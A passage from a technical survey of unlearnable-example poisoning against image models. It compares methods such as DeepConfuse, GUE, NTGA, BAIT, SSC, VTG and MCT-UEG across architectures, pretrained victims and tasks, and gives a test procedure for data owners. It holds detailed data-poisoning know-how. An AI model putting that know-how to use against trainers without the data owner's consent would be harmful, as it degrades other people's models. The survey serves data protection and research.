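van Vlijmen and colleagues also measured peak accuracy, again with a ResNet-18 surrogate. Each cell in the table gives final accuracy followed by peak accuracy. "ShortcutGen combined" merges the noise from generators trained with and without augmentation.

| Victim model | No noise | Targeted adversarial | DeepConfuse | ShortcutGen combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
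| VGG-11 | 91.42%, 91.42% | 21.93%, 50.37% | 15.94%, 24.25% | 9.91%, 30.83% |
| Small convolutional network | 67.56%, 67.67% | 28.28%, 46.34% | 16.66%, 24.19% | 13.58%, 46.54% |
| MobileNetV2 | 77.37%, 77.61% | 14.54%, 39.32% | 15.40%, 38.05% | 10.95%, 43.18% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.64%, 95.64% | 8.78%, 49.34% | 13.20%, 18.94% | 5.87%, 38.26% |

ShortcutGen gives the lowest final accuracy on all four networks, and DeepConfuse gives the lowest peak accuracy of these three methods. Which is better again depends on whether the trainer can stop early.

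DeepConfuse damaged the Wide ResNet more than any other network in these tests, but less than any other in those of Liu and colleagues (13.20% accuracy against 29.02%). The two groups used different training settings and may have used different versions of the network. A ranking of architectures by vulnerability therefore may not hold from one paper to another.

On MobileNetV2, error-minimising noise gave a final accuracy of 19.87% and a peak of 28.02%, while ShortcutGen without augmentation, which uses the same loss, gave 17.90% and 55.91%. The method with a generator left final accuracy about two points lower but peak accuracy about 28 points higher, though the two methods also treat their surrogates differently. With augmentation, ShortcutGen gave final and peak accuracies of about 39%.

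### The neural-tangent attack

In 2021, Yuan and Wu introduced the Neural Tangent Generalization Attack (NTGA), designed for use when the poisoner does not know the victim network's architecture. The poisoner uses a formula for the average behaviour of very wide networks instead of training one surrogate network.

The formula relies on the neural tangent kernel, which compares two images:

$$K(x_i,x_j)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta)\big].$$

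A large value means that a training step on one image strongly changes the network's output on the other. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel stops changing during training. With a squared loss, the network's average outputs on clean images after training for time $t$ are then

$$\bar f=K_{VD}\,K_{DD}^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta K_{DD}t}\big)Y_D .$$

$K_{DD}$ compares the perturbed training images with each other, $K_{VD}$ compares clean validation images with the perturbed training images, $Y_D$ contains the training labels, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The poisoner uses projected gradient steps to raise the loss of these outputs on the clean images. The formula replaces the inner training problem, so the poisoner doesn't have to simulate a training run.

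Suppose there is one training image, with label 1, and that $K_{DD}=1$ and $\eta t=2$. The last factor is then $1-e^{-2}=0.865$. If a clean image of the same class has a kernel value of 0.8 with the training image, the network outputs 0.69 for it. If noise added to the training image lowers this kernel value to 0.2, the output falls to 0.17, so training on the perturbed image has little effect on the network's output for the clean one.

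In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) call NTGA the first attack of its kind to work in a black-box setting, where the poisoner has no information about the victim model. They argue that methods built on a predetermined model may transfer less well. But error-minimising noise and DeepConfuse don't require information about the victim model either, and NTGA must also assume a type of network to compute its kernel.

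Their own experiment does not show that NTGA transfers better. They trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images with eight kinds of noise. The model reached 55.32% accuracy with NTGA, compared with 30.76% with error-minimising noise and 40.21% with DeepConfuse. Only autoregressive noise (57.95%) and error-maximising noise (76.56%) were weaker than NTGA. Yuan and Wu had reported that NTGA beat DeepConfuse when the attacker did not know the victim model's architecture.

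Published results for NTGA also vary unusually widely. After poisoning, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reaches 11.83% accuracy in one 2026 paper, 23.11% in another and 40.78% in a result that Hapuarachchi and Xiong quote from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues.

### Vision transformers and shallow networks

Zhu and colleagues made the widest comparison, testing nine kinds of noise on eight networks. These included ViT-B, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate, and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. Two others have only two or three fully connected layers. The surrogate was a ResNet-18 for every kind of noise except NTGA, which used an ensemble of fully connected networks.

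| Victim model | No noise | Error-minimising | Targeted adversarial | NTGA | Autoregressive | GUE | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.45% | 24.17% | 11.21% | 23.11% | 17.41% | 12.04% | 9.95% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.16% | 23.57% | 11.66% | 19.01% | 15.28% | 12.99% | 9.98% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.91% | 24.87% | 11.80% | 19.83% | 16.50% | 12.46% | 9.93% |
| WRN-34-10 | 96.03% | 24.25% | 11.28% | 21.92% | 14.62% | 13.22% | 10.68% |
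| ViT-B | 90.92% | 27.35% | 24.21% | 43.55% | 24.16% | 17.72% | 15.51% |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68% | 26.30% | 31.38% | 44.06% | 73.33% | 13.30% | 10.80% |
| Three layers | 62.12% | 28.54% | 61.03% | 44.81% | 62.02% | 16.97% | 14.16% |
| Two layers | 56.15% | 32.50% | 55.78% | 39.34% | 56.75% | 22.08% | 17.82% |

MI-UE, which lowers the mutual information between clean and perturbed features, gives the lowest accuracy on every network. Most kinds of noise are weaker on the transformer than on the large convolutional networks, but error-minimising noise is only about three points weaker on it than on a ResNet-18.

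These results also suggest that GUE does not depend on the training schedule its inventors chose. Zhu and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.5, fifty times that of Liu and colleagues, and trained for twice as many epochs. On the three networks that both groups tested, their GUE accuracies differ by at most 1.3 points.

Targeted adversarial and autoregressive noise have almost no effect on the fully connected networks. Zhu and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of depth, because shallow networks, unlike deep ones, do not amplify small changes in the input. That can't be the whole explanation, since GUE still removes more than half of the two-layer network's accuracy.

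How easily a simple model can read the noise fits the results better. Hapuarachchi and Xiong fitted a linear classifier to perturbed CIFAR-10 images, and five of their methods also appear in the tests by Zhu and colleagues:

| Noise | Linear fit of the perturbed images | Clean accuracy of the two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 99.98% | 32.50% |
| NTGA | 99.79% | 39.34% |
| Robust error-minimising | 77.82% | 47.37% |
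| Error-maximising | 76.12% | 55.78% |
| Autoregressive | 48.75% | 56.75% |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns. Five methods are too few to prove the connection, and the two groups made their noise separately. But the pattern makes sense, because a two-layer network can't use a shortcut it can't detect. DeepConfuse had a linear fit of 98.99%, so it should also work on shallow networks.

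Similarity between surrogate and victim matters less than one might expect. NTGA used fully connected surrogates, yet its noise did far more damage to the ResNets than to the fully connected networks.

### Whether generators transfer better

GUE beats error-minimising noise on all eight networks in this comparison, but MI-UE, which searches for noise image by image, beats GUE on all eight. Results for the other two generators, DeepConfuse and ShortcutGen, vary more from one architecture to another than those for class-wise error-minimising noise. The comparison therefore shows differences between individual methods, each with its own objective, surrogate and training procedure, rather than a transfer advantage for generators.

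None of the comparisons above is a direct test, which would keep the objective and surrogate the same and change only what produces the noise.

### Trainers who use no labels

In contrastive learning, the trainer makes two altered copies of each image, usually by cropping it and changing its colours. The network learns to give copies of the same image similar features and copies of different images dissimilar ones. The trainer uses labels only afterwards, to fit a simple classifier to the learned features.

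Contrastive learning removes the main benefit of learning label-based noise. A pattern shared by all birds helps a network tell birds from ships, but contrastive learning also requires it to tell one bird from another, so the network still has to use the content of the images. Strong colour changes and crops may also damage the noise before it reaches the network.

*Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2023) presents TUE, a method that makes noise meant to work against training both with and without labels. It adapts error-minimising noise to the contrastive loss, so the noise makes the two copies of an image easy to match. It also adds a term that draws the noise of each class together and separates it from the noise of other classes, which gives a model trained with labels a shortcut to learn.

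Transferable Unlearnable Examples (TUE) transfers less widely than its name suggests. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, it reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with labels to 11.25%, but the vision transformer still reached 35.54% and the three-layer network 56.55%. TUE has almost no effect on some pretrained models.

TUE needs a surrogate trained by contrastive learning, which takes much more computation than ordinary training. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024), by Wang, Zhu and Gao, presents two attacks that target both kinds of learning but need only an ordinary classifier as the surrogate. Both attacks apply augmentations as strong as those of contrastive learning while making the noise. One minimises the classifier's loss, and the other is a form of adversarial poisoning.

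As with input augmentation in ShortcutGen, stronger augmentation may make the noise less effective against an ordinary trainer, so the poisoner should test that case too.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Many trainers start with a network that has already learned from ImageNet and fine-tune it on their own images. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li and colleagues tested existing noise on such networks, with all layers free to change. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

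| Pretrained victim | No noise | Error-minimising | TUE | GUE | One for All | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.10% | 61.82% | 82.72% | 23.17% | 65.70% | 14.40% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.48% | 57.54% | 85.68% | 71.42% | 72.81% | 14.82% |
| VGG-11 | 88.39% | 80.90% | 87.67% | 45.77% | 50.80% | 22.14% |
| DenseNet-121 | 87.17% | 63.31% | 86.30% | 72.31% | 74.89% | 20.32% |

GUE is no longer stable across architectures when the models are pretrained. It still works on ResNet-18, but ResNet-50 and DenseNet keep more than 70% accuracy. On SVHN, a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 91.74% accuracy with GUE, almost the same as the 92.09% it reached on clean images.

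Li and colleagues ran several tests to find out why. They replaced the layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 with random ones, a few at a time, and the noise became more effective with each replacement. Training on images with error-minimising noise barely moved the weights of a network that started from random weights, but it moved those of a pretrained network about as much as training on clean images did. The pretrained network's accuracy on clean test images rose along with its training accuracy, so it was learning real features.

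Pretraining helps the trainer most when its data resemble the poisoned data. On CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, a ResNet-18 reached 48.58% accuracy after pretraining on CIFAR-100, which contains similar objects, but 28.33% after pretraining on SVHN, which contains house numbers.

The size of the effect depends on how the trainer fine-tunes. Li and colleagues used a low learning rate of 0.001, and their pretrained ResNet-18 reached 84.10% accuracy on clean images, about ten points below the usual result when training from random weights. A low rate keeps the network close to its pretrained features, which may help the trainer when the images are poisoned. With error-minimising noise, a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 57.54% accuracy in Li and colleagues' tests and 30.76% in those of Hapuarachchi and Xiong.

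### BAIT, a remedy for pretrained victims

An obvious remedy is to make the noise with a pretrained surrogate. When Li and colleagues did this for error-minimising noise, the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 61.82% to 59.84%. With the robust version of the noise, it fell more, from 74.46% to 56.08%.

BAIT also uses a pretrained surrogate but changes the objective so that the noise has to outweigh the image's content. Its effectiveness depends on the choice of wrong classes. Using only the most easily confused classes left 23.68% accuracy, adding random classes reduced this to 20.60%, and adding the least similar classes reduced it to 14.40%.

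BAIT trains a generator but then averages its output within each class, so the published noise is class-wise. The poisoner therefore needs the label of each new image to choose the noise pattern, which removes one of the main reasons to train a generator.

The table above shows BAIT under favourable conditions, because Li and colleagues made and tested the noise on the same pretrained architecture. They also tested noise from a ResNet-18 surrogate on other pretrained networks, including three kinds of transformer, and BAIT still lowered accuracy more than the other methods. The transformers strongly resisted those other methods, with accuracy staying above 90% on CIFAR-10 under TUE and above 80% on CIFAR-100 under GUE.

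BAIT's results on CIFAR-100 are weaker. Pretrained networks kept between 20.77% and 28.02% accuracy, at least twenty times the level of random guessing.

### Freezing the early layers

A trainer can also freeze some pretrained layers and train only the rest. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tested this with the four main blocks of a ResNet-18. The table compares freezing the last two blocks with freezing the first two, with training from random weights as a baseline.

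| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Random weights, nothing frozen | Pretrained, last two blocks frozen | Pretrained, first two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.40% | 93.42% | 90.54% |
| Error-minimising | 18.47% | 43.15% | 64.93% |
| NTGA | 11.83% | 14.57% | 67.12% |
| Autoregressive | 13.91% | 12.41% | 79.27% |

Freezing the first two blocks lowers accuracy by about three points when the training images are clean and recovers most of the lost accuracy when they are poisoned. It also makes training faster, so a trainer may do it without suspecting that the images contain noise.

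Wang and colleagues attribute this to the early layers, which respond mainly to coarse patterns after pretraining on natural images. Natural images have most of their energy in coarse patterns, while the noise has relatively more in fine ones. Frozen early layers can't adapt to the noise, so less of it reaches the layers that are still learning. In the first two stages of the network, the features of clean and perturbed images had a cosine similarity above 0.98.

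A similarity of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees, so the noise can still change the feature vector by roughly a fifth of its length. The filter therefore removes only part of the noise, which may be why even the best-protected networks above do not reach their clean accuracy.

To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues pretrained networks with extra classifiers attached to the early layers, which forced those layers to distinguish classes. As they gave these classifiers more weight, accuracy under error-minimising noise rose from 66.47% to 80.57%. This supports the idea that the early layers play a role, though the comparison does not include the same networks trained on clean images.

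They also made noise with a surrogate that had the same pretrained weights as the victim. With the surrogate's earliest layers frozen, this noise held the victim's accuracy to between 10% and 28%. When the victim had the same architecture but started from different pretrained weights, accuracy rose to 45% or more, so the noise lost much of its effect.

### Noise that gets through frozen layers

Wang and colleagues propose Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC), which makes noise without knowing the victim's weights. The poisoner repeats two steps:

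1. Train the surrogate briefly on perturbed images. Besides the usual loss, penalise any difference between its early features on a perturbed image and those of a frozen reference network on the clean image.
2. Adjust the noise with one signed gradient step to lower the surrogate's classification loss, then return the surrogate to its earlier weights.

The penalty compares Gram matrices, which measure how strongly each pair of channels is active together across the whole image. If two channels have the values (1, 0, 2) and (2, 1, 0) at three positions, the matrix has 5 and 5 on its diagonal and 2 elsewhere. Two images can have the same matrix even if their details are in different places.

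The penalty acts on the surrogate's weights and does not appear in the noise update. It therefore encourages natural-looking features only indirectly, by keeping the surrogate's early layers similar to the reference network's.

Wang and colleagues tested SSC on four ImageNet-pretrained architectures and three datasets, with the victim's first convolutional layer and first block frozen. The victims' accuracy averaged 32.06% with SSC and 45.95% with the best rival method across these twelve tests. When victims were trained from random weights instead, NTGA reduced accuracy more than SSC did on all three datasets.

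In the same tests, average accuracy was 58.54% with error-minimising noise. With the generators, it was 57.55% for VTG and 60.67% for GUE. GUE did better than error-minimising noise on all four networks for CIFAR-10, but worse on three of the four for CIFAR-100 and on all four for Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes.

SSC's average can't be compared directly with BAIT's results, because Li and colleagues let every layer of the victim model change. A data owner who expects trainers to freeze layers has direct evidence only for SSC, but BAIT has the stronger results for full fine-tuning.

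### Other tasks and captioned images

Poisoned images may also be used to train models for tasks other than classification. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) tested existing noise on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor photographs with labels for many vision tasks. Models trained on the perturbed images still did well on tasks such as semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. This is probably because a pattern tied to one label for the whole image contains no information about where the chair ends and the floor begins.

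The paper also proposes a measure of unlearnability that does not depend on test accuracy alone. It is based on how sharply the loss changes around each parameter, and compares the distribution of these values in a model trained on clean images with that in a model trained on perturbed ones. An owner who wants to prevent every use of a photograph would still need to test the tasks that matter, because a model that fails at classification may succeed at another task.

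Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from captioned images, so there may be no fixed set of classes for the noise to indicate. *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* (2024) therefore changes both the image and its caption. Wang and colleagues describe it as jointly optimising image perturbations and text triggers. The owner must therefore control the caption as well as the image. A trainer who replaces the captions would remove the text trigger and leave only the image noise.

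## Transfer to images and datasets the generator has not seen

A generator saves work only if its noise also poisons images outside its training set, and the break-even numbers given earlier depend on this. Transfer is easiest to new images of the same classes, because the generator has learned to tell those classes apart. Transfer to a new dataset is harder, because it may contain classes that were not in the generator's training set. Someone may also train a model on the images for a task other than classification, such as outlining objects.

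### New images from the same dataset

To test GUE on new images, Liu and colleagues trained its generator on a random part of the CIFAR-10 training set and then used it to perturb all 50,000 images. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed set reached about 20% clean test accuracy when the generator had trained on 60% of the images, and 13.25% when the generator had trained on all of them.

The perturbed set included the 30,000 images that the generator had trained on, so this result doesn't show how well the noise worked on the 20,000 new ones alone. But in the mixtures that Huang and colleagues tested, accuracy stayed above 86% even when only a fifth of the images were clean. If failed noise leaves an image about as useful as a clean one, GUE's noise must have worked on well over half of the new images.

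Liu and colleagues ran the same test with DeepConfuse and ShortcutGen on both CIFAR datasets and conclude from the accuracy curves that GUE generalises much better. On CIFAR-10, GUE was already 9 to 11 points ahead when all three generators had trained on the full set, so part of its lead does not come from better transfer to new images. CIFAR-100 gives a fairer comparison with ShortcutGen, because the two methods were almost level there when trained on the full set.

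Liu and colleagues also write that the DeepConfuse paper does not discuss how well its generator generalises. But the paper's noise-only test provides some evidence, because the noise revealed the class of unseen CIFAR-10 images nearly as often as it did for training images.

### New datasets with other classes

Van Vlijmen and colleagues tested generators trained on CIFAR-10 on MNIST and a subset of ImageNet. The table shows the final and then the peak clean accuracy of a ResNet-18.

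| Noise from a generator trained on CIFAR-10 | MNIST | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00%, 100.00% | 89.60%, 89.60% |
| DeepConfuse | 97.39%, 98.66% | 84.40%, 86.20% |
| ShortcutGen without augmentation | 95.91%, 98.15% | 83.60%, 84.40% |
| ShortcutGen with augmentation | 99.03%, 99.06% | 84.80%, 85.80% |
| ShortcutGen combined | 86.59%, 97.55% | 85.40%, 86.00% |

The combined version gives almost no protection, although van Vlijmen and colleagues see potential in it because it lowers final accuracy on both datasets. On MNIST, a trainer who stops at peak accuracy loses only about 2.5 points. On the ImageNet subset, the combined version leaves final accuracy higher than the other three kinds of noise do, and all four lower accuracy by only 4 to 6 points. Random noise at the usual budget lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 4 points, so much of the ImageNet drop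 may have nothing to do with the generators' training. A random-noise control would have shown whether this is the case.

Van Vlijmen and colleagues examined the generator's internal features to explain why the noise worked better on MNIST. They used t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors on a plane so that similar vectors tend to be close together. The CIFAR-10 classes formed fully separate clusters, the MNIST digits overlapped somewhat, and the ImageNet classes overlapped more. If two classes have similar features in the generator, it will probably give them similar noise, which the victim model can't use to tell them apart. Van Vlijmen and colleagues therefore suggest that a generator with more general features could work on unseen data.

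This explanation is plausible, but it is based on plots of three datasets. Separate clusters are also not enough, because the later layers still have to turn the differences between clusters into noise that a victim model can easily learn.

GUE's success on new CIFAR-10 images does not carry over to other datasets either. In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested noise made on CIFAR-100 and applied to CIFAR-10. Models trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images kept more than 90% accuracy with GUE's noise, but only 9.98% with noise from the paper's own generator, also called FUSE. They train FUSE with a random band of image frequencies removed at each step, so that its noise doesn't depend on any one band. A generator can work across datasets, but training it to poison one dataset well does not ensure this. One for All, which Chen and colleagues trained on the much more varied ImageNet,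 also transferred well to other datasets.

### Class-wise noise from another dataset

Error-minimising noise made on one dataset can also poison another if the poisoner knows the labels. Huang and colleagues made class-wise patterns on all of ImageNet, with the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. For each CIFAR-10 class, they chose the ImageNet class that looked most similar and added its pattern to the CIFAR-10 images. A ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 trained on these images all had about 10% accuracy on clean images, which is what random guessing would give.

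The transferred noise was slightly weaker at first, and the models still learned some useful features in the first epoch of training. Huang and colleagues suspect that patterns made for narrow ImageNet classes suit the broader CIFAR-10 classes less well. They also tried perturbing only the airplane, car, ship and truck classes. The model failed on those four and did as well as before on the other six.

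This result beats every generator result in the table above, but the test is less demanding. The poisoner uses the label to choose the pattern, so no model has to recognise an unfamiliar image. Matching the classes by appearance may not matter much, since random, unoptimised patterns also reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 10% in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. An owner with labelled images can therefore reuse class-wise patterns with little effort, although they are easy to expose.

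*Transferable Unlearnable Examples* calls this "data-wise" transfer. The poisoner stores perturbations made on one dataset and applies them to new images, using a rule to choose the perturbation for each image. With class-wise noise, the poisoner can choose by the image's label. Sample-wise noise has no such obvious rule, because each perturbation was made for one image.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether sample-wise noise transfers between datasets. They perturbed the ship images in CIFAR-10 and added them to CIFAR-100 as an extra class. A model trained on the enlarged dataset reached 60% accuracy on clean ships early in training but could not recognise them by the end. Because the noise stayed on the images it was made for, the test shows that it still works when those images are mixed into a different dataset, but not that it works on new images.

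The face-recognition study comes closer to what an individual user would do, because it made the noise with the help of photos of 100 people from CelebA, a separate face dataset. The user would therefore need a small public collection of faces, but not the company's training data.

### VTG, a generator designed for transfer

In their paper on the Versatile Transferable Generator (VTG), Li et al. argue that most existing noise is too closely tied to the dataset used to make it. They train a generator on one labelled source dataset and then use it on others without retraining. Training has three main parts:

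1. The generator produces noise for a source image, and the poisoner adds it to the image. A surrogate classifier then predicts the label, and the poisoner updates the generator to lower the loss, as with error-minimising noise.
2. A second module, called adversarial domain augmentation, creates versions of the data that look unlike the source dataset. The noise has to lower the loss on these as well.
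3. A further loss, called perturbation-label coupling, compares the noise on its own with the class labels.

If $x'$ is the perturbed image and $\tilde x'$ a perturbed version in the altered style, the first two parts use the loss

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f'(x';\theta),\,y\big)+\mathcal{L}\big(f'(\tilde x';\theta),\,y\big).$$

The augmentation is meant to keep the generator from relying on details such as the lighting or texture of the source photographs.

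The coupling loss uses a label encoder, which turns each class name, such as "airplane" or "bus", into a vector. If $S_{i,k}$ is a score for how well the noise on image $i$ matches label $k$, the loss for a batch of $B$ images and $K$ classes is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLC}}=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(S_{i,y_i})}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(S_{i,k})}.$$

Suppose there are three classes and the image shows a bus. The loss is 0.24 if the noise scores 2 for "bus" and 0 for each of the other classes, and 1.10 if it scores the same for all three. The generator therefore lowers the loss by producing noise that scores higher for the correct label than for the others.

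With the classification loss alone, the generator could strengthen the real features of a bus. The coupling loss leaves the image out, so the noise has to indicate the class by itself. This loss therefore trains the generator directly for the property that the noise-only test on DeepConfuse measured after training.

Unlike DeepConfuse and GUE, VTG also adds the penalty $\max(0,\|\delta\|_\infty-\epsilon)$, which is zero as long as no pixel changes by more than the noise budget $\epsilon$. At a budget of 8/255, noise whose largest pixel change is 10/255 gets a penalty of 2/255. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the noise for every new image stays within the budget, so a generator trained this way should also clip its output.

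### What VTG's tests cover

Li et al. test five kinds of transfer:

| Name in the paper | What changes |
|---|---|
| Intra-domain | nothing, which is the usual test |
| Cross-domain | the style of the images, with the same classes |
| Cross-task | the classes and the kind of images |
| Cross-space | also the size of the images |
| Cross-architecture | the victim model |

"Cross-task" is a misleading name, because the trainer's task is still classification. The cross-domain tests use PACS, a dataset with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. In the cross-space tests, the PACS images are 224 by 224 pixels and the other images are 32 by 32.

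Li et al. report that VTG reduces accuracy to the level of random guessing in every intra-domain and cross-task setting on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Random guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 1% on CIFAR-100. They also report that the noise remains effective across styles, image sizes and architectures, and when they train the generator on images from the first 100 ImageNet classes.

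The cross-task result is the most surprising. Domain augmentation prepares the generator for unfamiliar styles, and the coupling loss uses only the source labels, so neither teaches the generator to separate classes it has never seen. For example, a generator trained on CIFAR-10 would have to give the house numbers 3 and 7 different noise without having learned to distinguish digits. This is possible if its features differ between the two, as the ShortcutGen plots of MNIST suggest they might. It would be harder with two similar breeds of dog, because the generator may produce much the same noise for both, and the victim model would then have to use the image itself to tell them apart.

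In the tests of Shallow Semantic Camouflage, VTG did hardly better than error-minimising noise against pretrained models with frozen early layers. According to *MUGEN*, the transfer tests for VTG and One for All stay mostly within computer vision. FUSE shares five authors with VTG, so its results are not independent support for the approach.

### Noise for image segmentation

Noise made for classification transfers poorly to image segmentation, which divides a picture into meaningful regions. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li and colleagues optimised BAIT noise on CIFAR-10 and tested it on Pascal VOC 2012, a dataset with outlined objects. BAIT reduced segmentation quality for only several classes, and did better than linearly separable noise on five.

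*UnSeg* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator for segmentation. Its surrogate performs interactive segmentation, in which a user marks an object with a point, a box or a rough outline and the model finds its exact shape. The poisoner alternates between training the surrogate on perturbed images and training the generator to lower the surrogate's loss. This applies the reasoning of error-minimising noise to object outlines instead of class labels. The paper shows examples of the noise on ten datasets, including one of lung images.

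*Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples* compares UnSeg with its own generator, MCT-UEG. Both generators trained on HQSeg-44K, a segmentation dataset, and then perturbed COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The comparison covers panoptic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class and, where possible, to an individual object; instance segmentation, which outlines each object; and detection, which draws a box around each object. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean stronger noise.

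| Noise on COCO | Panoptic segmentation | Instance segmentation | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 43.7 | 48.7 |
| Random | 47.1 | 39.5 | 47.4 |
| Linearly separable | 11.3 | 10.8 | 38.9 |
| UnSeg | 4.2 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| MCT-UEG | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

UnSeg's noise made all three models fail almost completely, although its generator had never trained on COCO or on object detection. MCT-UEG was only slightly more effective here. The two differ much more on tasks less related to finding objects.

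### Training a generator to work on unseen tasks

MCT-UEG starts from the same alternating procedure as UnSeg but changes how the generator learns from several tasks. The poisoner keeps one surrogate for each available task and splits the tasks into two groups. If $L_A$ is the generator's loss on a task from one group and $L_B$ its loss on a task from the other, each update has four steps:

1. Take a practice step that lowers $L_A$, which gives the weights $\psi'=\psi-\alpha\nabla L_A(\psi)$.
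2. Measure $L_B(\psi')$ and compute how the original weights $\psi$ should change to lower it.
3. Take a separate step in the opposite direction, which raises $L_A$, and measure how much the loss rises.
4. Discard both practice steps and update the real weights to lower $L_A$, $L_B(\psi')$ and the rise from step 3.

The second step looks one update ahead, as DeepConfuse does. For a small step,

$$L_B(\psi')\approx L_B(\psi)-\alpha\,\nabla L_B(\psi)\cdot\nabla L_A(\psi).$$

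Lowering this value also raises the dot product, so training moves the generator toward weights at which an improvement on one task also improves the other. (DeepConfuse lowers a similar dot product so that training on perturbed images does not help on clean ones.) The hope is that noise that helps against both known tasks will also help against an unknown one.

The third step favours weights where the loss is flat, so that small changes in the data should weaken the noise less. To save time, the method reuses average gradients from earlier updates for tasks not involved in the current update.

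A wider test used about 25,000 training images from Taskonomy and a noise budget of 8/255. The table covers two versions of each generator, one trained only on interactive segmentation and the other on semantic segmentation, object detection and human pose estimation. More effective noise lowers the first two scores in the table and raises the last two, which measure errors.

| Noise on Taskonomy | Semantic segmentation | Scene recognition | Keypoint error | Inpainting error |
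|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 71.0% | 3.1 | 59.3 |
| Random | 39.0 | 69.4% | 3.2 | 60.1 |
| UnSeg, interactive segmentation | 36.6 | 68.9% | 4.9 | 61.5 |
| MCT-UEG, interactive segmentation | 21.5 | 45.2% | 16.5 | 80.4 |
| UnSeg, three tasks | 9.2 | 61.9% | 5.5 | 62.7 |
| MCT-UEG, three tasks | 7.5 | 33.0% | 22.5 | 133.2 |

The UnSeg generator almost completely stopped models from learning segmentation on COCO, but it did little better than random noise on Taskonomy, even for segmentation. The change of dataset, victim model or noise budget must therefore have contributed to its failure, as well as any change of task.

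Training on three tasks improved both generators, though their semantic segmentation scores no longer measure transfer to a new task. On scene recognition, which was still a new task, accuracy was much lower with the look-ahead method (33.0%) than without it (61.9%). A model with 33% accuracy has still learned something, so "unexploitable" overstates the result.

The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, use the version trained on interactive segmentation. Scene-recognition accuracy was 45.2% with the full method, 54.0% without the flatness term and 57.0% without the look-ahead. When the generator still trained on the second task but without looking ahead, accuracy was 56.1%, close to the 57.0% with no second-task signal. This suggests that the benefit comes from making the tasks agree, not from adding another task to the update. The full method took 32.1 hours to train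 on four RTX 4090 cards, and UnSeg took 29.2 hours.

### How to check a generator before using it on new data

The published results don't show whether a generator will work on a particular owner's photographs, so the owner has to test it. The test needs labelled images, even if the finished generator will run without labels:

1. Before training the generator, set aside some images from every class and all the images from several other classes.
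2. Train the generator on the rest, then use it to perturb both held-out sets.
3. Train a fresh model on each perturbed set, with no images that the generator has seen.
4. Train the same model on clean copies of each set and on copies with random noise at the same budget.
5. Measure final and peak accuracy on clean test images of the same classes.

Testing new images from familiar classes separately from images of new classes shows whether the generator fails on new images in general or only on new classes. If the data owner will publish images that differ in size or style from the generator's training images, the test images should differ in the same way. An owner who is worried about segmentation or another task has to train a model for that task to test whether the noise protects against it.

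Each held-out set must be large enough for a model trained on its clean images to perform well. Otherwise accuracy will be low even without the noise, and useless noise may seem effective. With CIFAR-100, an owner could train the generator on 80 classes and hold out the other 20, which leaves 10,000 training images in the held-out set.

Accuracy is easier to compare between sets if the owner calculates how much of the model's advantage over guessing the noise removes:

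$$\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{poisoned accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{chance}}.$$

This is about 88% for GUE trained on 60% of CIFAR-10. It is only 15% for the combined ShortcutGen noise on MNIST, even when measured by final accuracy.

A quicker test can rule out a bad generator. The owner trains a small convolutional network to predict the class from the noise alone, using noise generated for held-out images, and tests it on noise not used in training. If the network does little better than guessing, the noise contains no simple signal for the victim model to learn, and the generator is unlikely to protect those images. If the network does much better than guessing, the owner still needs the full test, because the victim model will train on the image and noise together and may learn from both.

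## Adversarial training and the attacks built to survive it

In most of the tests so far, the trainer trained on the perturbed images in the usual way. A trainer who suspects poisoning can use adversarial training instead. For each batch, the trainer first searches for the small change to every image that raises the model's loss the most, and then updates the weights on the changed images:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\mu_i\|_\infty\le r}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i+\mu_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

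Here $\delta_i$ is the poisoner's noise, $\mu_i$ is the trainer's change, and $r$ is the adversarial radius, the most that the trainer may change any pixel value. A model that gives the right answer under every such change can't rely on patterns that a change of size $r$ would erase, and poisoning noise is usually such a pattern.

### How it undoes the poisoning

*Better Safe Than Sorry* gives the theoretical reason, which applies when the radius is at least as large as the noise budget. The trainer's permitted changes then include $\mu_i=-\delta_i$, which restores the clean image exactly. The worst permitted change must raise the loss at least as far as this one does, so

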